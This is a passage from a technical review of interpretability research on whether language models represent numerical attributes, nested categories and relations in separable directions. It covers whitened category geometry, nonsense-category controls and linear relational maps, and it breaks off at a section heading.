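A direction that changes the birth year a model states might do so only by making certain digits more likely. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". They fitted PLS directions for birth year, death year and latitude in Llama3-8B, then added the first direction to the representation of the second name.

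For birth and death years, these edits flipped many more answers than edits in random directions did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. This supports the view that the model uses the direction as a value and not just to choose digits. For latitude, the edits did little better than random ones, but the model was right on only 56% of latitude comparisons before the edits.

El-Shangiti and colleagues mainly tested each direction on its own attribute, so their results don't establish whether a birth-year direction would also flip comparisons of death year or latitude.

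### Hidden countries and hidden numbers

If numbers are especially prone to entanglement, a model should separate discrete concepts more cleanly than numerical ones. Hong, Vasudeva and Sharan (2025) studied both kinds in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, using unstated concepts that the model has to infer from the prompt.

Their discrete concept was a country. Given "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," a model has to work out that the answer is the capital of the country containing Shanghai. In Gemma-2-27B, Hong and colleagues found a small group of attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that seemed to carry the country. They copied these heads' output from a prompt about universities and telephone codes into one about cities and capitals. The capital of the copied country then ranked among the model's top ten answers at least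 73% of the time, and first more than 40% of the time. The heads therefore carry the country in a form that works for either kind of answer.

For numbers, a separate two-layer model was trained on sequences such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", where the hidden concept is the amount to add, here 4. The average representations for different amounts lay almost exactly on a line, which accounted for over 99.9% of their variance. Moving along the line gave intermediate amounts. In a similar task with points on a circle, two directions captured 94% to 97% of the variation due to the radius.

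Numerical concepts look extremely clean in the small model, but comparing it with Gemma is not fair. Gemma learned from ordinary text and has to keep countries separate from many other facts. The small model learned a single task in which one number set the rule, and averaging over 200 sequences removed most other variation. The results still show that a numerical concept can have its own simple code, so entanglement is not inevitable for numbers.

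### Size, output tokens or fame

The excess correlation between quantities could come from a shared code for size, from the tokens that numerical answers share, or from the fame of the entities.

Shared output tokens are unlikely to explain most of the read-out overlap. If probes were picking up the number the model was about to produce, the overlap should largely disappear when the prompt contains only a name. Takagi and colleagues found that about two thirds to nine tenths of the average correlation with other attributes remained. But these averages include natural correlations, so the excess for particular pairs could still depend on the question. Output tokens may also explain some of the side effects that Heinzerling and Inui found, since their models always answered with a number.

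Fame could plausibly explain why area and population appear to share a code. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare entities on ten numerical attributes. They balanced the questions so that fame was independent of the correct answer, the order of the names and the model's knowledge. The models were still about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more popular entity was also the larger one. A probe for area that partly measures fame would therefore tend to predict population too.

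The strongest evidence for a shared code for size is that edits to many quantities also push unrelated ones upwards. Fame can't easily explain this, since it would have to rise with latitude, longitude and birth year alike. The probe results support a shared code less well. With such a code, a population probe should give higher values for more northerly places when the question is about latitude. But Takagi and colleagues report that the signs of the probe correlations roughly follow those in the world, where population and latitude correlate negatively. They also found no single subspace that encodes every quantity.

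Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that two models encode numbers, durations and distances on roughly logarithmic scales, so that 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. This similarity doesn't show that the quantities share one code, because each could have its own logarithmic scale in a separate subspace.

Most likely, a partly shared code for size causes many of the side effects, while fame and learned associations account for much of the excess correlation between area and population. This judgement combines results from experiments on different models, and no study has tested all three explanations together.

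One useful test would be to add a birth-year direction to the model's representation of a mountain's name and ask whether that mountain is higher than another. Birth years and elevations have no natural connection, and the answer contains no number. Researchers should balance the pairs for fame, as in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment, and compare the edit with random directions and with a direction fitted to fame. If shifting toward later birth years made the model more likely to answer that the mountain is higher, a shared code for size would be the best explanation. If the edit changed only the elevations the model gave in metres, and not its comparisons, shared output tokens would be more likely. To test the role of fame directly, researchers could check whether the excess correlation between area and population disappears among equally famous places.

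## Categories and hierarchies: whether nested classes occupy separate directions

Categories, unlike numbers, can be nested. Every mammal is an animal, so a model can't treat "mammal" and "animal" as independent concepts. It could still represent whether something is an animal separately from what kind of animal it is. One theory predicts that language models encode these two pieces of information along perpendicular directions, and measurements on Gemma, a family of open models from Google, roughly fit the prediction. But nonsense categories can produce similar geometry, and perpendicular directions don't guarantee that changing one category leaves others unchanged.

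### A direction for "animal" that favours no particular animal

The theory comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, and it concerns the last step of a language model, the choice of the next word. By then the model has turned the text x into a vector ℓ(x), and it has a fixed vector g(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability of each word is

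P(y | x) = exp(ℓ(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(ℓ(x) · g(y′)), summed over all words y′.

Adding a vector v to ℓ(x) therefore raises the score of each word y by v · g(y).

Park and colleagues treat "animal" as a set of words. Steering towards "animal" should make those words more likely without changing anything that can vary independently, such as whether the word is English or French. It also shouldn't change how likely mammal words are relative to bird words. A vector that favoured mammals would encode a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

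The condition on mammals and birds determines most of the geometry. If "dog" had a larger dot product with the animal vector than "sparrow", adding the vector would make "dog" more likely relative to "sparrow". So every animal word must have the same dot product with the vector. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of 0 with it. Park and colleagues then scale the vector so that its dot product with each animal word equals the vector's squared length.

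The vectors a = (2, 0) for "animal", m = (2, 2) for "mammal" and b = (2, −2) for "bird" meet all of these conditions.

| Word | Word vector | Dot product with a | Dot product with m | Dot product with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| sparrow | (2, −2) | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| oak | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vectors for "animal" (a) and "mammal" (m) have a cosine of 0.71, so they are not perpendicular, which is reasonable when one category contains the other. But the step from "animal" to "mammal", m − a = (0, 2), is perpendicular to a. Adding half of a to the text vector raises the scores of "dog" and "sparrow" by 2 each. Both become about 7.4 times as likely relative to "oak", and the odds of "dog" against "sparrow" stay the same.

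The theory predicts the same pattern throughout a hierarchy. The step from "plant" to "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "mammal" to "bird", and successive steps down one branch should be perpendicular to each other.

Categories that exclude each other should form a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on), so no category's vector is a weighted average of the others. Suppose the vector for "dog" has a dot product of 8 with "mammal" and 0 with "bird". If the vector for "fish" lay halfway between "mammal" and "bird", its dot product with "dog" would be 4, but it has to be 0 because a dog isn't a fish.

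All of this assumes that a model has category vectors free of the side effects Park and colleagues rule out. They prove that such vectors must have this arrangement, but not that vectors in this arrangement have no side effects.

### The test on 957 concepts

The angle between two directions depends on the coordinates. Stretching all the word vectors along one axis, and shrinking the text vectors to match, leaves every probability unchanged but alters the angles. Park and colleagues choose their coordinates by whitening, which centres the word vectors and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction:

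g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where γ(y) is the model's original vector for the word and E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary. This can change angles a lot. Suppose two concept directions are (1, 2) and (1, −2), with a cosine of −0.6, and the words vary twice as much along the second axis as along the first. If the axes are uncorrelated, whitening halves the second coordinate relative to the first. The directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

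Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. "Dog", for example, belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". They kept 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each concept, they fitted a vector on some of its words, looking for a direction along which those words had similar values well away from zero. They then tested the vector on the concept's remaining words.

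The dot product of a word's vector with a category's vector, divided by the category vector's squared length, should be 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. In Gemma-2B, this value was near 1 for unseen words in most noun categories and near 0 for random words. The pattern disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words. The difference between a child category's vector and its parent's was also nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

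### Similar geometry for nonsense categories

Two forum posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the perpendicular directions and simplices mean very little. Both describe applying the original code to six groups of emotion words and to five nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "cactus" and "submarine".

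The nonsense categories also formed simplices and produced perpendicular directions. Animal categories did the same when random numbers replaced Gemma's trained word vectors. Words for joy had values spread around zero along the sadness direction, whereas the posts argue that opposites should have negative values.

High dimension explains part of this. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.022. Random points form simplices even more easily, because three almost never lie on a line and four almost never lie in a plane.

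Whitening pushes the words further apart. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then fit the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* gives an example with a vocabulary of six letters, where a, b and c are "bleggs" and a alone is a "lant". Give each letter its own axis. The vector for "blegg" is then the average of its three letters, and the vector for "lant" is the letter a:

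blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0).

The step from "blegg" to "lant" is perpendicular to "blegg", since their dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, even though neither category means anything.

Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its word vectors perpendicular, but it may make many of them nearly so. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise warns that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts can't vary independently.

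The objection about joy and sadness is weaker. In Park and colleagues' theory, the vector for "sadness" should give 0 for every word outside the category, including both "bliss" and "toaster". The opposition between joy and sadness should appear along the direction from one to the other. A value of zero is therefore consistent with the theory, though it also means that a category's vector can't distinguish its opposite from something irrelevant.

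### What survives the objection

Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that the posts did not include a separately fitted vector for joy. Using the posts' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, and of 0.68 between sadness and the step from joy to sadness. The first value is about ten times what random directions would typically give, so the joy and sadness vectors are related. But neither value suggests that they are opposites, which would give cosines of −1 and 1 respectively.

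The reply also described new controls. One paired each category with a random parent, and the step from parent to child was then no longer perpendicular to the parent. This rules out the simplest version of the high-dimension argument, but it is an easy control to pass. If a parent p and a child z are unrelated and perpendicular, then

(z − p) · p = −p · p,

which is clearly below zero. With vectors of equal length, the cosine would be −0.71. The theory therefore requires the child to share a specific amount of its parent's direction, which random pairs generally don't.

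A harder control shuffled the word vectors but kept the nesting, so each nonsense parent category contained all the words of its child. These categories did produce perpendicular steps, for the same reason as the "bleggs". Park acknowledged that nesting alone can produce the effect.

He then split the training words so that parent and child no longer shared them, and only the real categories kept the pattern. This is the best evidence for the theory, because a vector for "animal" can only predict how strongly new mammal words express "animal" if the model encodes something that animals have in common. Together with the test on unseen words, it shows that real categories have a shared code that nonsense categories lack. The simplices are weak additional evidence, since almost any set of categories forms one.

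Real hierarchical structure can arise without a special mechanism for hierarchies, though. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) trace it to the tendency of words close together in WordNet to appear near each other in text. For instance, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism".

A small example shows how this produces perpendicular directions. Suppose the dot product of two word vectors depends only on how close the words are in the hierarchy. Let it be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for "bird" with "fish" or "flower" with "tree", and 0.1 for any animal with any plant. Then

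(bird + fish) · (bird − fish) = 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0

(flower + tree) · (bird − fish) = 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

The direction from plants to animals is therefore perpendicular to the direction from fish to birds. This requires only that birds and fish be equally close to plants. The model doesn't need a mechanism to separate the two distinctions.

Nava and Wyart prove that, under idealised conditions, the main directions of variation separate broad branches before narrow ones. One leading direction mostly reflects depth in the hierarchy. Of the rest, the most important separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in Gemma 2B's word vectors and in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it. The directions in real data are only approximately perpendicular.

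### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Park and colleagues examined only the vectors a model uses to choose its next word, and only words that form a single token. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examined the middle layers and included names longer than one token, such as Babe Ruth. They studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using facts the models got right.

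Their method works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", and approximate how it gets from the representation of "Osaka" to that of "Japan" with a linear map. Each type of hierarchy and each level has its own map.
2. Run the map backwards from "Japan" to get a vector for things that are part of Japan.
3. Measure accuracy by checking whether an entity's representation has its largest dot product with the vector of its true parent.
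4. Measure causality by subtracting the true parent's vector from the entity's representation, adding another parent's, and checking whether the new parent becomes more probable than the old one.

They tested the maps on branches that were absent from training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were:

| Hierarchy | Accuracy | Causality |
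|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 |

These scores let us compare different families of categories within one experiment, but not rank them by entanglement. An edit counts as successful on causality even if it also changes unrelated facts about the entity. The hierarchies also differ in size. At the second level, for example, there are 87 groups of organisms and only 21 of organisations, which may make the organisms harder to classify.

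The score also doesn't show how an edit affects other levels of the hierarchy. For example, one edit made the model place Silvassa, an Indian city, in Japan. If the levels stay consistent, the model should then also place Silvassa in Eastern Asia.

Some read-outs were inconsistent across levels. The vectors placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but correctly assigned it to Eastern Asia, and they classified dolphins as both cetaceans and fish. Sakata and colleagues fitted each level separately, so these errors show only that the read-outs can be inconsistent, not that the model represents the levels separately.

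The maps worked best when restricted to about 150 to 250 of the models' roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues then applied a map learned from one hierarchy to another. It often still identified the right parents, but the edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs almost never. This is another case where a read-out doesn't predict the effect of an intervention. The subspaces for different hierarchies also overlapped less than those within one hierarchy, so the part of the representation that controls a place's country seems largely separate from the part that controls a person's profession.

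This is weaker evidence against entanglement than it seems, because a city has no profession and an athlete is not part of a country the way a city is. To test whether two categories are entangled, researchers need entities that belong to both. For example, a person can be both a scientist and a European. If these categories are not entangled, an edit should be able to change one while preserving the other.

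Sakata and colleagues found that the hierarchies have a similar shape even though their subspaces differ. Categories cluster by branch and then spread out by level. The researchers measured the distance between two sets of points by comparing their overall shapes, without matching individual points. The distance between two hierarchies was typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary texts, such as film reviews.

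Some of that gap may arise because the points for the hierarchies were category vectors that had passed through the learned maps, while the nouns were unprocessed representations. Putting unrelated groups of nouns through the same steps would have given a fairer baseline.

### Whether a category is more than its attributes

The work discussed so far represents each category with its own vector. A category could instead be represented as a combination of attributes. "Bird" would then be hard to separate from "has feathers" because the attribute is part of how the category is represented, not just because the two share space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) develops this idea using formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory that defines a concept by its members and the attributes they share.

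In this account, each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and an animal has the attribute if its representation lies beyond the threshold along that direction. A category is the region where all its defining attributes hold, so "bird of prey" occupies the overlap between the regions for "bird" and "predator".

Xiong tested this on five WordNet domains, using GPT-4o to choose the attributes and decide which things had them. Xiong first tested whether a single direction could identify each attribute. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average F1 was 82.5% for animals, 82.4% for plants, 80.1% for food, 75.0% for cognition and 71.5% for events. Random directions scored 45% to 50%, and they scored lowest on the physical domains (animals, plants and food), so chance doesn't explain why those domains did better than cognition and events.

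The next test used these attributes to predict which categories contain others. If πA(k) is how strongly category A expresses attribute k, the score for A being a kind of B is

Inclusion(A in B) = Σₖ φ(πB(k)) σ(πA(k)) / Σₖ φ(πB(k)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). The φ terms give more weight to the attributes that B expresses strongly. Suppose there are only two attributes, flying and hunting. If "bird" has values of 0.8 and −0.6 and "eagle" has 0.6 and 0.8, the score for eagles being birds is 0.66, and the score for birds being eagles is 0.51. The difference comes from hunting, which eagles do and most birds don't.

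In Llama 3.1 8B, predictions based on these scores had an F1 of 77.1% for animals and 68.3% for events, with the other domains in between. Random directions scored 33% to 50%, so the attributes carry a good deal of information about the hierarchy.

But this doesn't establish that the model builds categories from attributes. Nearly everything with feathers is a bird, so a direction fitted to "has feathers" may really be a direction for "bird". The attributes could then predict the category even if the model never represented feathers separately. The labels also came from GPT-4o, which may exaggerate how consistently attributes go with categories.

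The attribute directions also overlap with each other. The directions for eating grass and eating plants are close together, as are those for swimming in water and living in the sea. Much of this overlap follows from what the attributes mean, since an animal that eats grass eats plants. As with a city's country and language, the overlap doesn't by itself show that the model confuses the attributes.

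Interventions could help settle the question, but Xiong didn't test any. If "bird" is only a bundle of attributes, removing enough of them from the representation of "sparrow" should make the model stop treating it as a bird. If the category has its own code, the model should be able to say a sparrow can't fly while still calling it a bird, as it presumably does for penguins. The test would have to include attributes that birds often lack, because otherwise the two explanations predict nearly the same answers.

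The closest intervention evidence is from RAVEL, where swapping an object's biological category usually left its color, size and texture unchanged. None of those attributes defines a biological category, so the result doesn't show whether the category can be changed without changing the attributes that define it.

### Why perpendicular directions can still have side effects

The two-dimensional example meets every condition of the theory, yet one of its directions has a side effect. Suppose "dog", "sparrow" and "oak" are the only words and are equally likely, so the probability of an animal is 67%. Moving the text vector by (0, 1), along the step from "animal" to "mammal", raises the score of "dog" by 2, lowers that of "sparrow" by 2 and leaves "oak" unchanged. The probability of an animal is now

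(e² + e⁻²) / (e² + e⁻² + 1) ≈ 88%.

The edit was perpendicular to the animal vector, but it still made an animal more likely, because raising the score of "dog" increases the total for animals by more than lowering the score of "sparrow" reduces it. The theory allows this. It requires that moving along the animal vector leave the balance of mammals and birds unchanged, but not that changing this balance leave the probability of an animal unchanged.

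Editing a concept in a middle layer can also have side effects, even if its direction is perpendicular to those of other concepts, because later layers are not linear. Suppose "animal" and "lives in water" have perpendicular directions, and a neuron in a later layer adds the two values, subtracts 1 and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. A positive output makes the word "fish" more likely. For an animal with a value of 1 for "animal" and 0 for "lives in water", the neuron outputs 0. Raising the second value to 1 changes the output to 1, and the model becomes more likely to call the animal a fish.

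Directions that are perpendicular in Park and colleagues' whitened coordinates may be far from perpendicular in the original word-vector space, so steering with the original word vectors could produce side effects. In the earlier example, the directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) had a cosine of −0.6 before whitening. Adding (1, 2) directly to the text vector would change the score of a word at (1, −2) by 1 − 4 = −3. Adding the matching direction for the text vector, (1, 0.5), would change that score by 1 − 1 = 0.

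Distance between concepts helps predict the side effects of steering. The correlations in *Stories in Space* imply that it accounts for about 42% of the variation in these side effects for emotions and 18% for story themes. However, some side effects may be appropriate, since a story that expresses more joy will usually express more contentment as well. To isolate entanglement, an experiment would have to compare the model's side effects with those that people consider a natural result of changing the steered concept.

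## Relations: whether they are kept apart from each other and from the things they connect

A relation links two things, so it can be entangled in more ways than a category can. The feature for "is the CEO of" might also encode other relations, such as where a company has its headquarters, or it might mainly encode the fact that the subject is a company. Experiments on language models find both kinds of overlap, mostly between relations that apply to the same kind of subject or have the same kind of answer. But only one of these experiments disrupted one relation and measured the effect on others, and it switched neurons off instead of swapping values. Researchers therefore know less about how changing one relation affects others than about how changing one attribute affects others.

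### Approximating a relation with a matrix

To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from its representation of Miles Davis to the final vector from which it predicts "trumpet". This step runs through many non-linear layers. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a much simpler formula could stand in for it:

F(s) ≈ βWs + b,

where s is the representation of the subject (Miles Davis) in an intermediate layer, F(s) is the model's final vector, W is a matrix, b is an offset and β is a correction factor. This is a linear relational embedding (LRE). Each relation has its own W and b, which stay the same for every subject. In GPT-J, W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 17 million numbers.

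Hernandez and colleagues didn't train W to give the right answers. They calculated it from the model:

1. Choose eight facts, such as eight musicians and their instruments.
2. For each musician, put the other seven facts in the prompt as examples. Then calculate the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in F(s) would change if each number in s changed slightly.
3. Average the eight Jacobians to get W.
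4. For each musician, subtract the Jacobian times s from F(s), and average the results to get b.

To do the same calculation with a single number, suppose F(s) = s² and the only example is s = 3. The output is 9 and the slope is 6, so the approximation is 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 it gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. The maps for real relations also underestimated how much the output changes between subjects, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by 2.25 in GPT-J.

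Each map was scored on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the map's top word matches the model's own answer for new subjects. Causality is how often an edit based on the map makes the model give a different subject's answer. For example, to change the model's answer for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar", the edit takes the difference between the final vectors for a guitarist and for Miles Davis, then runs it backwards through the map to find what to add to the representation of Miles Davis.

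The table gives the average score in GPT-J for each type of relation, calculated from the scores for individual relations. Hernandez and colleagues list scores for only six of the seven bias relations.

| Type | Relations | Mean faithfulness | Lowest | Highest | Mean causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 6 | 0.83 | 0.68 (typical age for an occupation) | 0.98 (typical gender for an occupation) | 0.98 |
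| Linguistic | 6 | 0.78 | 0.57 (last letter of a word) | 0.98 (comparative of an adjective) | 0.92 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 0.64 | 0.29 (tool for a task) | 0.87 (phase of matter of a substance) | 0.88 |
| Factual | 26 | 0.48 | 0.06 (CEO of a company) | 0.92 (largest city of a country) | 0.72 |

Scores vary much more among the factual relations than between types of relation. The maps for a company's CEO, a person's father and a person's mother scored only 0.06, 0.07 and 0.14, although Hernandez and colleagues tested them on facts that GPT-J gets right. No other linear method they tried scored above 0.06 on CEOs. They noticed that the lowest-scoring relations have names of people or companies as answers, and suggested that the model can't encode so many possible answers linearly in a single layer.

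These are also clear examples of relations, whereas attributes with few possible values did better. The map for a fruit's outside color, for instance, scored 0.78. The number of different answers could explain this gap between relations and attributes within this experiment. The eleven maps with at most six different answers average 0.74, and the five with at least 100 average 0.18.

The number of answers isn't the whole explanation either. Each of the 24 countries in the data has a different capital, yet the map for capitals scored 0.88.

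Some scores are too high because Hernandez and colleagues check only the first token of an answer. The 69 universities in the data start with 37 different tokens, so a map can often be marked correct for producing "University". The same problem affects fathers, whose 968 names start with 400 different tokens, so their score of 0.07 looks even worse.

### One map for several relations

A map fitted to one relation may not be specific to it. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. For example, they took the map from foods to their countries, applied it to landmarks, and checked whether it gave each landmark's country. They scored the maps against the correct answer rather than the model's own answer, so their scores are not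 directly comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues.

Among the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own relation and poorly on others, although several scored above 0.7 on a relation they weren't fitted to. Some of these successes were superficial. For example, the map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective.

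Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations, deliberately including groups that lead to the same kind of answer. The maps fell into blocks. Maps that give a country worked on one another's subjects, whether landmarks or languages. Maps for the opposites of adjectives and nouns were also interchangeable. Scores were zero between relations with nothing in common. The same blocks appeared in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

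Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of X", rather than individual relations, but the properties didn't always match their expectations. They had assumed all relations leading to a gender would form one block, but these split into two. One contained occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics, and the other contained names of actors, athletes and authors. Relations involving age didn't overlap at all. Another block contained relations whose answer is already part of the subject's name, such as theorems named after mathematicians, so the map only had to copy it.

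The country maps are more convincing evidence than the maps for gender or fruit color, because a guess among many countries is rarely right. The maps for the gender associated with occupations, degrees and characteristics all scored around 0.65 on each other's subjects. This is a modest success, since always giving the more common of the two possible answers scores at least 0.5. The maps for the inside and outside colors of fruit were also interchangeable, but they scored only about 0.3 even on their own relation.

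### Why shared maps are a form of entanglement

If the map that gives a food's country also gives a landmark's country, the feature for one relation carries information about another. This read-out overlap may be harmless, because nothing is both a food and a landmark.

The overlap becomes a problem when two relations have different answers of the same type for one entity. Marie Curie was born in Poland but spent her career in France. A single "country of X" map gives the same answer whether the question is about her birth or her career. If the model had only this shared code, an intervention on her country of birth would also change the model's answer about where she worked. Christ and colleagues don't test such cases, so their results show that relations *can* use the same map but don't rule out that the model distinguishes them for a single entity in some other way.

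The offset b is another reason for caution, because a map could score well by making country names more likely in general, while the subject's strongest association determines which country ranks first. "France" might then rank first for the Eiffel Tower under any map that favours countries. In that case, the overlap would be mostly in the type of answer, and the link between the tower and France would come from the representation of the tower.

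### Storing 47 relations in under a million numbers

The full matrices for 47 relations contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a model that builds every matrix from shared parts. In the simplest version, the matrix for relation R is

W_R = C (Σₖ rₖBₖ) A,

where A compresses the subject's representation to a few numbers, C expands the result back to full size, and each Bₖ is a small matrix. All relations share these parts and differ only in the weights rₖ. If A keeps 100 numbers and there are eight small matrices, the network needs about 932,000 numbers in total, including those that calculate the weights.

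Christ and colleagues trained such networks on the correct answers. Networks with fewer than a million parameters outperformed both the full matrices, which had a mean score of 0.41, and smaller matrices trained separately for each relation.

The comparison with the full matrices favours the networks, because Christ and colleagues estimated each full matrix from eight examples but trained the networks on the whole dataset. The networks did worse on facts they hadn't seen, where they matched or beat a baseline of always giving the most common answer for only 34 of the 47 relations. On the larger collection, their mean score for unseen facts was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for that baseline. The networks did more than memorise arbitrary pairs, since small networks failed to learn even the training facts when Christ and colleagues replaced the representations of subjects and objects with fixed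 random vectors.

The relations may compress well because they share dimensions, rather than because they share meaning. Christ and colleagues point out that most of the original 47 relations compress well even though their maps aren't interchangeable, so compression alone doesn't show that relations share maps. Different maps can combine the same dimensions in different ways. With a limit of a million numbers, a separate matrix for each relation could have only two dimensions, which already takes about 770,000 numbers across the 47 relations. In a shared network, every relation can use all 100 dimensions.

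Shared dimensions could still produce side effects, because swapping all of them would change many relations at once. But the researchers chose to keep the number of dimensions small, and the model may use others.

A network can also be trained to predict the map for an unseen relation from a representation of that relation. With ordinary relations, this worked only when the training set contained one so similar that their maps were practically interchangeable. It worked much more generally with arithmetic. When Christ and colleagues trained on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", the maps for unseen additions and subtractions had a mean score of 0.96. Unlike "is the CEO of" and "was born in", these relations differ from each other by a single quantity, so the network can estimate a missing map from those of neighbouring relations.

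### Why some relations have good linear maps

How well an LRE works may depend less on the relation than on what the model already associates with the subject. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B, where the LRE for capitals matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time and the LRE for fathers only 7.5%.

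They placed each subject in the prompt "… is known for" and calculated an average Jacobian from other subjects of the same type, such as other countries. Applying it to a new country gives a ranked list of words that the model is ready to produce about that country. For Russia, for example, the list might start with "vodka" and "Kremlin". The method, called an entity lens, uses no information about any relation. Rohweder and colleagues then checked how high the model's answer to a particular question, such as the country's capital, came in this list. Their score for a relation is

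A = −median(log₁₀ rank),

so a median rank of 10 gives −1 and a median rank of 1,000 gives −3.

Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LREs. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out, and rose to 0.78 after adjusting for how many subjects share each answer and how common the answer words are.

The exceptions mostly had very few or very many answers. The LRE for the gender of a name did much better than the entity lens predicted, since it had only two answers to choose from. The LREs for fathers, mothers and CEOs did worse than predicted, since almost every subject has a different answer. The map for universities also did better than predicted, but partly because of the first-token problem, since the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

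These results make it less likely that the type of relation explains why "capital of" is linear. The reason may instead be that a country's representation makes its capital prominent, while a person's representation rarely does the same for the name of the person's father. However, the evidence is correlational. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β for each LRE using the same subjects they scored it on, so the faithfulness figures are probably somewhat too high.

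A poor LRE score can also come from the way Hernandez and colleagues estimate the map. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, used a linear probe instead. They gave a model a sentence and a question about it, such as what tense it is in, and recorded the probability of each answer. They trained the probe to predict these probabilities from the representation of the sentence alone.

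In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the probe's top answers matched the model's with an F1 above 0.90 for tense and for whether a statement is true. For the language of a sentence, the F1 was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. The LREs came close to the probes only for truth, so they missed linear structure that the probes found. Valer and colleagues also found that linear probes worked from early layers for tense and language, while probes for truth improved towards the middle of the network.

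This doesn't solve the problem with the CEO relation. Valer and colleagues had thousands of sentences and at most 20 possible answers, but the 298 companies in the relations dataset have 287 different CEOs, so a probe would have almost no repeated answers to learn from. They also use "relation" to mean an attribute of a sentence, not a link between two entities.

Gemma gave nearly the same answer whenever they asked whether a sentence was subjective. A map whose output doesn't depend on the sentence could match those answers closely, so good agreement would not have shown that the model encodes subjectivity linearly.

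### Linear relations can still be inseparable

A linear map makes a relation easy to read, but it is little evidence that the relation can be changed without changing others. Suppose that a representation has two numbers, x and y, and that the model reads a city's country from x and its language from 0.8x + 0.6y. Both read-outs are linear. Raising x by 1 to change the country also raises the language reading by 0.8. An edit in the direction (0.6, −0.8) changes the country reading by 0.6 and leaves the language reading unchanged, so the two are separable. If the model instead read language from 2x, both read-outs would still be linear, but any edit that changed one would change the other.

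Conversely, a model could encode a company's CEO in a subspace that nothing else uses, but in a form that no linear map can decode. The CEO relation would then score badly on faithfulness without being entangled with anything.

The causality scores don't show whether relations are kept apart because, like the similar scores in Sakata and colleagues' work, they don't measure side effects. An edit that turned Miles Davis into the guitarist Cat Stevens in every respect would count as a complete success. Hernandez and colleagues looked at how fluently the model continued the text after some edits, but didn't test whether it still answered other questions about the same person correctly.

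Experiments on different models suggest that a map can reproduce a relation faithfully even when the attribute involved is hard to change separately. In GPT-J, the map for a verb's past tense had a faithfulness of 0.95, and the map for a country's language had a faithfulness of 0.88. In the RAVEL tests on Llama2-7B, verb forms were among the hardest attributes to change separately, and no method separated a city's country from its language.

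### Neurons that respond to one relation

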